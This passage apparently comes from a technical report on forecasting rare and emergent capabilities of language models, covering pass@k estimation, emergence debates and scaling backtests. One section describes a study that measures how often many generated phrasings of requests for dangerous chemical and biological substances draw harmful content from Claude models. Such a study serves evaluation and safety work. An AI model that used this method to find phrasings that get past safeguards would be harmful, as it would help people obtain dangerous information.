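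For a single dangerous task, a forecaster should therefore use the exponential formula. The benchmark's power law describes how slowly the model solves the hardest problems as attempts increase, and the dangerous task may not be as hard as those. The derivation also assumes that every problem has some chance of success. If a tenth of the problems are impossible for the model, average pass@k will level off at 90%. Even after 10,000 failures on a problem, a forecaster cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 0.01% with much confidence.

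### Predicting many attempts from a few

Chen and colleagues' estimator can't give pass@k when k is larger than the number of attempts the tester has made. To estimate pass@k for larger k, researchers have usually estimated it for small k, drawn a straight line through the results on logarithmic axes, and extended the line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) criticises this method for violating the assumptions of ordinary regression, because the points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. The power law that the straight line represents may also hold only at values of k far beyond the data. In the paper's tests, the extended line often predicted pass rates above 100%.

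They instead estimate how success rates vary between problems. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely. The prediction is then

average pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard function available in most statistical software. When k is large, α plays the part of the exponent b. The next table shows how much the spread matters for three invented benchmarks, all with an average success rate of 1%.

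| Spread of success rates | Average pass@100 | Average pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every problem | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Beta with α = 1, β = 99 | 50% | 91% |
| Beta with α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 22% | 37% |

Kazdan and colleagues also change how testers divide attempts among problems. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. Testers learn little about pass@1,000 from easy problems, because the model will solve them long before the 1,000th attempt.

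They tested the method on existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, covering mathematics, programming and harmful requests. Using an average of one to 100 attempts per problem, they predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 and compared the predictions with the full data. Their predictions were the most accurate across the models and datasets. An earlier estimator from Schaeffer and colleagues, which first sorted success rates into bins, consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

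This is good evidence for the combined method, but Kazdan and colleagues could not separate out the effect of the new allocation of attempts on the real data or check success rates below one in 10,000. They also treat attempts as independent, which excludes an attacker who changes approach after each failure. Their method predicts the results of further attempts by the same model, so a forecaster still needs a growth curve to predict its successor's success rate.

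### Forecasting the worst of many requests

A company that releases a model must also consider that users will phrase requests in millions of ways, and a few phrasings may work far better than the rest. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested only a few hundred requests and used the results to try to predict how well the most effective of many thousands would work. For each request, they measured the probability that the model's answer would contain a particular piece of harmful content.

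A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text, so a tester can read off the probability of one exact answer without waiting for it to appear. The tester can therefore measure probabilities of one in a million, which would almost always appear as zero in sampling. Jones and colleagues took the ten requests with the highest probabilities and fitted a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of requests. On the extended line, every tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p for the most effective request by the same factor. The square-root curve has the same shape, with compute in place of the number of requests.

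In an invented example, the most effective of 100 requests works once in a million attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The value of −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the most effective of 10,000 requests will work 0.2% of the time, and the most effective of 100,000 will work 1.7% of the time.

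For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a model to write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the responses of four Claude models. They made forecasts from groups of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from groups of 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings.

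Fitting a line to the ten highest scores gave an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude across all settings, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line-fitting method. Forecasts from the line-fitting method were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer should not treat a single such forecast as a safe upper limit.

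The probability of one exact answer is also a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a revealing keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the most effective request would work more than half the time. The keyword probabilities were much higher than the probabilities in the main experiment, which makes a small relative error easier to achieve. An answer can also contain the keyword without being helpful to anyone.

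The experiments drew the small and large groups from the same source. Real users may make different requests than testers do, and attackers learn from their failures. Jones and colleagues mention both problems. They also mention that a fit to only ten points depends heavily on which requests happened to be in the test.

### Estimating success on long tasks

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computing time when each attempt lasts hours. An *agent*, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line, might need thousands of runs before it completes a hard task once. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such small success rates. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests both.

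The milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. Testers start the agent at each stage as if it had already finished the earlier ones, measure how often it completes that stage, and multiply the rates together. Suppose a task has three stages, each with a success rate of 10%, so the overall rate is 0.1%. 100 full runs have a 90% chance of producing no successes, but 100 attempts at each stage should produce about ten successes per stage. The variance of the milestone estimate is about 37 times smaller than that of the estimate from full runs, according to the formulas of Højmark and colleagues.

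When an agent cannot complete a stage, Phuong and colleagues have an expert help it. At each step the model writes several continuations, and the software sorts them by the probability the model gave them. The expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If it is number i on the list, the researchers multiply the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The idea is that a model that needs more help from the expert is less likely to succeed alone.

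This heavily penalises easy steps. Even if every continuation would have worked, choosing the first one halves the estimate, so ten easy steps reduce it to about one in 1,000. Højmark and colleagues point out that the correct factor for such a step is close to 1.

The researchers tested both methods with GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 on ten tasks involving programming, calculation and logic puzzles. They ran each task in full 100 times and attempted each milestone 100 times. For the expert method, they did only three runs per task, with 16 continuations at each step. Five of the tasks show the range of results.

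| Task | Success in full runs | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Follow puzzles from file to file | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The milestone method worked well when Højmark and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the agent also gave every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The measured rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with a correct final answer, which is usually what matters in practice, the rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method underestimated it in all seven. Agents often reached the right answer without passing every milestone in the expected way.

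The expert estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the true rates. The doubling task has eight stages, and the estimate of 0.4% is what you get by halving 100% eight times. Højmark and colleagues judge the expert method unreliable for safety decisions. They recommend adapting methods that engineers and physicists use for rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling. This method copies the most promising runs partway through and reduces the weight of each copy to keep the estimate unbiased.

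Their test provides less evidence about rare successes, since only one of the ten tasks had a success rate below 25%. On that task, which involved modifying a program, the agent met the stricter standard once in 100 runs, while the milestone estimate was 0.1% with an upper limit of 0.3%. The difference could be due to chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 0.3% would succeed at least once in about a quarter of sets of 100 runs. The three correct final answers are much harder to explain by chance.

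Across these ten tasks, the true rate ranged from about the same as the milestone estimate to 30 times higher. An error that varies this much may not cancel when a forecaster compares two models to measure growth, as it would if milestones underestimated both by the same factor. The gap may also widen as models improve, if stronger models find more ways to finish a task without following the milestones, and progress would then look slower than it is.

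## Whether sudden gains across model sizes are real

Repeated sampling shows how often one model succeeds. To find out how the success rate grows with model size, researchers test families of models that a developer has trained in much the same way at several sizes. On some tasks, the smaller models in a family fail almost every time and the largest usually succeeds. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether the models' abilities jump or only their scores do.

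### Jumps in early language models

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows, but its performance on a specific task can rise abruptly and without warning. They compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. Their "abrupt" scaling is close to what Wei and colleagues called emergence in the same year.

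The clearest example of a sudden gain from Ganguli and colleagues is three-digit addition by GPT-3 models. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

These numbers are close to the opening example, so the growth curves can be tried on them. If the rate was exactly 1% at 6 billion parameters, the logistic curve through the first two results gives 99% at 175 billion, and the square-root curve gives 72%. A lower rate at 6 billion would raise both forecasts. Someone who had tested the 13-billion model therefore had good reason to expect the largest one to add well. With results from only the smaller models, all near zero, they would have needed a great many attempts to estimate a trend.

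Performance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, improved with less warning. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at any size, up to about 5 × 10^23 training operations. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be at fault and proposed training a different kind of network. But Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, beat guessing when trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, about eight times as many as the largest GPT-3.

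Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained part of the pattern. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, many small improvements may not raise the score until they add up. On six tasks with sudden gains, they found that the probability the models gave to the correct answer was improving at model sizes where the test score was still flat. They did not consider this a full explanation, because it did not let them predict the size at which the score would rise. Some of the jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where an answer cannot be partly correct.

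### How steady gains in each part become a sudden gain in the whole

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a calculation. Suppose that an answer has n parts, such as the digits of a sum, and that the model gets each part right with probability q, whatever happened in the others. If the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, the success rate is

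p = q^n

With 20 parts, the formula gives the following rates.

| Success rate on each part, q | Average number of wrong parts | Success rate on the whole, p |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 79% | 4.2 | 0.9% |
| 89% | 2.2 | 9.7% |
| 97% | 0.6 | 54% |

In the last three rows, p is roughly 1%, 10% and 50%. It rises by nine points and then by 44, while q rises by ten points and then by eight. The 29-point gain in q between the first two rows would be invisible on a percentage chart of p.

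To connect this to model size, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assumed that the error on each part falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N. In slightly simpler notation than theirs,

−ln q = (c/N)^a, and therefore −ln p = n(c/N)^a

where c and a are positive constants. This is the square-root curve again, with parameters in place of compute.

Adding parts to the answer moves the curve towards larger models without changing its shape. To reach the same success rate on an answer with twice as many parts, a model needs 2^(1/a) times as many parameters, or four times as many if a is 0.5. An ability that needs long chains of correct steps will therefore seem to arrive later than one that needs short chains, even if every step improves at the same pace.

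### Tests on language and vision models

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two two-digit numbers and add two four-digit numbers. On the longer answers, the share of perfect answers jumped at the largest model. They then scored the same outputs by counting how many tokens (short pieces of text, such as a digit or a word) someone would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

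They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance. The share of perfect answers fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed any sign of sudden gains. In a list Wei labelled by hand, two all-or-nothing methods, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases. The tasks, scoring methods and model families form almost 90,000 combinations, so a few sudden gains could appear by chance.

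"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes jumps produced on purpose. As small networks that compressed and rebuilt photographs grew, their average error fell steadily, but the number of photographs they rebuilt to within a fixed error limit rose suddenly.

The experiments are good evidence that scoring can create a jump, and that it did so in GPT-3's arithmetic. They don't show that scoring causes every jump, and the paper says that language models may have real emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious when he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

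*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to judge arithmetic, because a model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 has only one wrong digit but is out by 7,000. It also objects that the search of BIG-Bench used a demanding definition of a jump. The search divided the range of scores by the typical difference between neighbouring models and required a result above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, though most people would call the last step sudden.

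The survey also cites French-to-English translation, where a jump remained even though the scoring method, BLEU, gives partial credit. But BLEU can create jumps too, which weakens this example. It rewards matching sequences of up to four words, and the appendix by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo shows that it can give zero to a translation with no matching four-word sequence.

Another objection is that a logarithmic chart makes the rise look smoother without making it smaller. On the arithmetic tasks, the last increase in model size still took accuracy from about 10% or less to nearly 100%. A forecaster can see on the chart that the smaller models were improving, but if the next model makes a jump that large, there will be little time to act on the warning.

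### When only the whole task counts

For many dangerous tasks, an all-or-nothing score is right. An intruder who completes 19 of the 20 steps of a break-in has not broken in, and a password with one wrong character does not work. The danger then depends on p, so it can appear suddenly even if q has been rising steadily for years.

A smooth measure can still give earlier and more precise warning. If a model attempts a 20-part task 100 times, testers can score 2,000 parts. If the model gets 79% of them right and the parts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for q, the success rate per part, runs from about 77% to 81%. That puts p, the success rate on the whole task, between 0.6% and 1.4%. If testers scored only whole tasks, one success in 100 attempts would put p anywhere between 0.03% and 5.4%. For a model with a q of 50%, scoring the parts is the only practical method, because the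 model would complete the whole task only about once in a million attempts.

But the testers must know the parts, and how they combine, before the jump happens, and a smooth measure is much easier to find afterwards. They also need to check that errors on different parts are independent, because the same q can occur with very different values of p. Consider three models that each get 95% of the parts right on a 20-part task. One makes its errors at random and completes the task 36% of the time. Another always fails at the same step and never completes it. The third gets every part wrong in one attempt out of 20 and every part right in the others, so it completes the task 95% of the time.

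Steele and Katz (2026) give a small security-related example in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*. Their models read invented documents about a person or company and tried to work out a password-like string, such as a relative's name followed by a birth year, within 50 guesses. Steele and Katz separately measured how many of the relevant facts each model found. In these runs, three copies of the model worked together in different roles.

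| Model | Relevant facts found | Strings worked out |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 92% | 80% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 89% | 53% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 82% | 20% |

Small differences in how well the models find facts come with large differences in the final result, much as they would if p = q^n, but no single n fits. LLaMA-3's results imply an n of about 2.8. With that n, LLaMA-2 should have worked out 57% of the strings, but it worked out only 20%. Although the rates are rough, with only 15 strings per model, chance would rarely produce such a large gap. Steele and Katz conclude that the hard part was combining the facts, which a tester would have missed by measuring only how well the models found them.

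### Abilities that appear at a particular training loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found some sudden gains that remain even under measures that give credit for partial progress, which suggests that scoring does not cause all of them. The paper compares models by *pre-training loss* instead of size. This loss is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the actual next token in its training text. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 11%, and a loss of 2.0 to 13.5%.

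"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports tests of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on twelve sets of questions in English and Chinese. The tests used copies of each model saved about every 43 billion tokens during training. On eight sets, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options each), a similar Chinese set, and school mathematics problems in both languages. On these four, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The results for the three sizes lay on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

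Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam sets with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, improved earlier, but they argue that this was not real progress. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better), even though neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

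This argument also affects the 2023 finding by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that jumps by LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappeared on four BIG-Bench tasks when they switched from accuracy to the Brier score. Du and colleagues reply that, if their assumption about how the scores were scaled is correct, only the largest LaMDA model did better on those tasks than it would have by giving every answer equal probability. The smooth improvement in the smaller models may then have been only a shift from confident guesses to cautious ones.

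In the experiments, scores began to rise once the loss fell below 2.2, and they rose gradually. A developer who tested often would therefore see results slightly above guessing before it saw high ones, but it could not predict the loss at which the rise would begin.

After someone has found the bend, the loss becomes useful for forecasting. If the amount of training text is fixed, the loss of a model with N parameters roughly follows

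L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^a

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and a are constants. Setting L(N) equal to a known threshold η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability should begin to appear:

N = N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/a)

This would help developers whose models have not yet reached the threshold, but not the developer whose model crosses it first. The value of 2.2 also applies only to models trained on the same text, split into tokens the same way. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities.

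The survey also describes a 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large set of web text and measured how many of the facts the models learned. Learning began abruptly at a certain model size, and also at a certain share of biographies in the mixture. Both jumps remained when the researchers measured loss, which is continuous. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a modest change in the training data could produce a jump between two models of equal size that forecasters could not predict from a chart of success against compute.

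### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced a further problem with multiple-choice tests to the incorrect answer options. They examined five families of open models on twelve well-known tests. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' scores followed training compute at each stage of turning raw probabilities into a mark.

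The first stage is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next stage divides the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options, which lowered that share to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered it further.

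To predict whether a model will answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a forecaster needs to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as that of the correct one. Suppose a small model gives 1% to the correct answer and 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2% to the three wrong ones. It chooses correctly, and the correct answer has half of the total probability across the four options. A larger model gives 3% to the correct answer but 4%, 2% and 1% to the others. It gets the question wrong even though the probability of the correct answer has tripled, because one of the wrong options has become eight times as likely.

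The Brier score was hardly more predictable than the share of probability the model gave the correct answer. This weakens the 2023 paper's advice to use continuous measures for forecasting. Schaeffer was the lead author of both papers. A continuous measure helps only if it leaves out whatever is hard to predict, but one that leaves out the incorrect answer options may no longer show whether the model can answer the question.

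The models had at most 13 billion parameters. The results are for single questions, and an average over thousands of questions can be much steadier. This problem affects multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge but not tasks such as breaking into a network, which have no list of wrong options.

### Identical training with different results

A model's success rate can also depend on the training run's *seed*, a number that determines random choices such as the starting values of the parameters. The comparisons so far have left this out, treating the success rate as fixed by the model's size and training. Most comparisons across sizes use one run per size, because large runs are expensive.

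Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on artificial counting and addition tasks, using different random seeds. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the networks formed two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded, with few in between. As size increased, the share in the successful group rose smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes these experiments in detail.

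To see how this affects a chart, suppose that networks in one group never complete the task and networks in the other complete it 90% of the time.

| Model size | Share of runs in the successful group | Average success rate | Most common success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Second | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Largest | 95% | 85.5% | 90% |

The average rises smoothly, but no single network has a success rate of 18% or 54%. A developer that trains one model of each size might see success rates of 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the ability emerges at the third size. With different random seeds, it might see 0%, 90%, 0% and 90%, and conclude that the test is unreliable.

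Better scoring does not remove these groups. For a test closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers of two small Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to random values. They trained the models further on mixtures of news text and exam questions, using 80 different seeds. When exam questions made up 10% or 20% of the mixture, the results clearly did not form a single cluster, even on a continuous measure of error. The continuous measure sometimes revealed a low group that accuracy hid.

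Nobody has trained dozens of copies of a leading model to see whether some gain an ability and others don't, and resetting a few layers is very different from training from scratch. If copies do differ in this way, a forecast for the next model should give both the probability that it has the ability and its success rate if it does. Repeated sampling would not help estimate that probability, because it measures only the one model that the developer trained.

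Testing small models would also require several seeds at each size. If 20% of runs at a given size gain the ability, a single run has a 20% chance of finding it, while ten runs have an 89% chance of finding it at least once. However, the second group of networks appeared abruptly as size increased, so below a certain size even many seeds might not produce a model with the ability.

### Many small jumps in a smooth total

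Smooth overall progress and sudden gains on individual tasks can both be real. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Michaud and colleagues (2023), describes a mechanism that could explain this, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo discuss as a possible source of genuine jumps. The paper treats the ability to predict text as a collection of separate skills, or *quanta*, each of which a network either has or lacks. Larger networks can learn more of these skills, and a task that needs several becomes possible when the network has learned the last one.

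A simple calculation shows how sudden gains in individual skills can add up to smooth overall progress. Suppose that a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of all text needs skill k, so that half of the text needs the first skill, a sixth needs the second and a twelfth needs the third. These shares add up to one. If networks learn the most useful skills first, a network with m skills fails on a share 1/(m + 1) of the text. With nine skills it fails on 10%, with 99 on 1% and with 999 on 0.1%. Plotted against the number of skills on logarithmic axes, the failure rate is almost a straight line, even though the network learns each skill all at once.

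In this example, learning skill 500 reduces the total error by 0.0004 percentage points. That is too small to see on a chart of training loss, even if skill 500 was the last one the network needed to break into a computer. If a task requires skills 40, 300 and 2,000, the network's success rate would stay at zero while it learned the first 1,999 skills, and rise only after it learned skill 2,000.

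A small model may fail a task because it lacks a necessary skill or because it has to get many uncertain steps right in a row. If every step sometimes succeeds, small models will complete the task very rarely, and enough attempts will show the success rate rising with model size. A model that lacks a necessary skill will never succeed, however many attempts the tester makes. GPT-3's arithmetic looks like a chain of uncertain steps, since every model that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested did better than chance. A forecaster can't assume that the same holds for a dangerous task that no model has completed.

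In a 2025 study that *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* summarises, Sun and Wang looked for jumps in the scores of several thousand models on twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard and found none. Scores changed gradually with size and sometimes fell. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones. This is good evidence that broad benchmark scores rarely jump across a large population of models, but weak evidence about single skills, because each score averages many questions and the models differ in design and training. If each kind of model gains a skill suddenly but at a different size, the combined curve will still be smooth.

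Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whose argument the survey adopts, think that performance curves cannot settle the question. They would call an ability emergent only if researchers can identify a compact mechanism inside the network that explains it. Forecasters may not care about the word, but such a mechanism could give them something to measure in small models before the ability appears, which the scoring debate does not. Researchers have begun to find mechanisms for a handful of abilities, but they have not yet looked for them in most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues listed as emergent.

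## Tests of predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Where nobody has found such a mechanism, forecasters can still extrapolate from the scores of smaller models, and several groups have tested how well this works. Fitting a curve after all the results are in proves little, because a flexible enough formula fits almost anything. A *backtest* is harder to pass, because researchers fit the curve to the smaller models only, then compare it with a larger model whose results already exist. But they can still try several formulas and publish the one that fits best, which they can't do if they register a prediction before the large model is finished.

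### OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4

OpenAI described the best-known registered prediction in its 2023 report on GPT-4. Before the company had finished training GPT-4, it registered how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, the 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues had tested Codex. It used only information from before the training run, and none of the smaller models behind the prediction had used more than 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

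−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E is the average over a group of problems, C is training compute, and α and k are positive numbers to fit. The pass rate is the success rate p. On a single problem, the formula has the shape of the square-root curve.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups, according to how well smaller models did on them. It published a chart for the third-easiest group only, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that the predictions for the other groups were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The formula has no minimum failure rate, so the predicted rate falls toward zero as compute increases. Some failures on easy problems may have causes that more compute does not fix, such as an unclear question.

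The formula also covers only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, given a large number of samples, because very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. OpenAI supposed that the same relation held for the remaining problems but did not show this.

For safety, this restriction matters more than the miss on the easy group. If a model with 1/1,000 of the compute occasionally writes a working attack program, its developer already knows that the ability is coming. Forecasters worry most about tasks that small models never complete, and the GPT-4 prediction provides no evidence about them. The restriction can also distort the trend. Among problems that a small model solves about once per sampling budget, those it happens to solve are kept and the rest are dropped, so the small model looks better than it is and growth looks slower.

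Outsiders cannot repeat the test because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute. The company said it planned to register predictions for more abilities before future training runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

### Two ways to average success rates

OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the success rates, which is different from taking the logarithm of the average. Suppose a model solves one task 1% of the time and another task every time. Its average success rate is about 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, √(0.01 × 1), or 10%.

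| Success rates on two tasks | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% and 100% | 50.5% | 10% |
| 10% and 100% | 55% | 32% |
| 0.01% and 100% | 50% | 1% |

When the harder task improves from 1% to 10%, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, while the geometric mean triples, so the geometric mean better shows early progress on hard tasks. But even if a forecast that the geometric mean will reach 10% is correct, the model could solve a tenth of the tasks or half of them, because the arithmetic mean is never lower than the geometric mean and can be much higher. OpenAI's six groups reduce this problem, since success rates within a group are more alike.

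Averaging the logarithms also has a mathematical justification. If each problem i follows −ln p_i = α_i C^(−k) with the same k, the average of −ln p_i follows the same formula, with α_i replaced by its average, but the logarithm of the average success rate does not. Over a short range, the resulting error may be small. For example, suppose a model solves two problems 1% and 50% of the time, and each step in compute halves −ln p for both. The average success rate goes from 25.5% to 40% and then 58%. A power law fitted to the first two averages would forecast 55% for the third.

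### Sampling until a success appears

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring very low success rates. PassUntil samples answers to a problem until r of them pass, then estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples taken. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 samples if a problem remained unsolved. This let them measure rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

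The estimate r/K is too high on average when r is this small. With r = 1 and a true rate of 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%, because a few early successes pull it up. With a true rate of 10%, the average estimate is 26%, so a tenfold improvement would look like a 5.5-fold one when averaged over many problems. The estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) avoids this bias but requires at least two successes.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and general text. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted the power law for −ln p both to each whole set of problems and to each problem separately. For the hardest problems, they also used the model's loss on the correct answer.

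| Task | Training data | Real success rate | One curve for the set | One curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | Mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Questions about dates | Mixture | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Films described in emojis | Mixture | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's summary gives only the result in the top row, where the forecast was off by 0.05% of the true score. Across all four tests, the method with one curve per problem was off by up to 19%, and the simpler method by 9% to 21%, so the near-perfect match must be partly luck. Hu and colleagues write that they made this prediction before training started, but they did not register it, so it is somewhat stronger evidence than a backtest and weaker evidence than OpenAI's prediction. The gap in model size was also small. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters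 as the next one and used about 2.6 times as much compute, because the training text grew in proportion.

These results still show that success rates well below 1% can follow a predictable curve. Success rates did not follow the usual curve on eight other tasks, which require a model to pick up deliberately unnatural patterns from examples. In five of the eight, the success rate grew faster than the power law predicts. In the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples, so the shape of the curve remained unclear. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to these tasks afterwards and did not claim to predict them.

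They prove that long chains of steps do not explain the acceleration, because if every step follows its own power law, the steps that improve slowly eventually limit the whole task and growth slows. They suggest instead that a network may contain two methods for solving the same task, and that the one that improves faster eventually takes over. The next table shows an invented example in which −ln p falls by a fifth per model for the slower-improving method and by half for the faster-improving one.

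| Model | −ln p, slow method | −ln p, fast method | Success rate of the better method | Forecast from models 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 20 | 0.01% | – |
| 2 | 7.4 | 10 | 0.06% | – |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.25 | 29% | 2% |

Even with perfect measurements of the first two models, a forecast would be wrong by a factor of more than ten by the fifth model. A formula with two methods fit the real data better than the plain power law, but it has more numbers to adjust. Hu and colleagues call their own check of the explanation superficial.

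### How small the smaller models can be

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues measured how far ahead such forecasts work, using the largest Pythia model as the target. They fitted the formula with a floor, −ln p = E₀ + A/C^α, to all Pythia checkpoints below a compute limit, compared the prediction with the target, and repeated this with different limits. Forecasts for 1 or 100 attempts per problem became reliable once the fit included a checkpoint with about 1/100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include one with about 1/30.

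For one attempt, the remaining error in −ln p was about 10%. An error of that size gives a forecast between 47% and 54% if the true success rate is 50%, and between 0.6% and 1.6% if it is 1%. That is accurate enough for most warning levels, but the forecast covered only about a 100-fold range of compute, compared with the 1,000-fold range that OpenAI reported. OpenAI had excluded the hardest problems and grouped the rest, which Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues think may explain some of its success. Their own test used half-trained checkpoints in place of fully trained small models.

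A formula with separate terms for parameters and training text fitted the Pythia results more closely, but predicted the largest model's results no better. The paper proves that the formula based only on compute describes models whose developers split compute optimally between model size and training text. If a company trains a small model on extra text, perhaps to make it cheap to run, the model should therefore perform worse than the curve predicts for its compute.

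Their other formula uses the *gold-answer likelihood* G, the average probability that a model gives to a reference solution, which testers can read off without sampling. The formula is

−ln(pass@k) = ξ + K(−ln G)^κ

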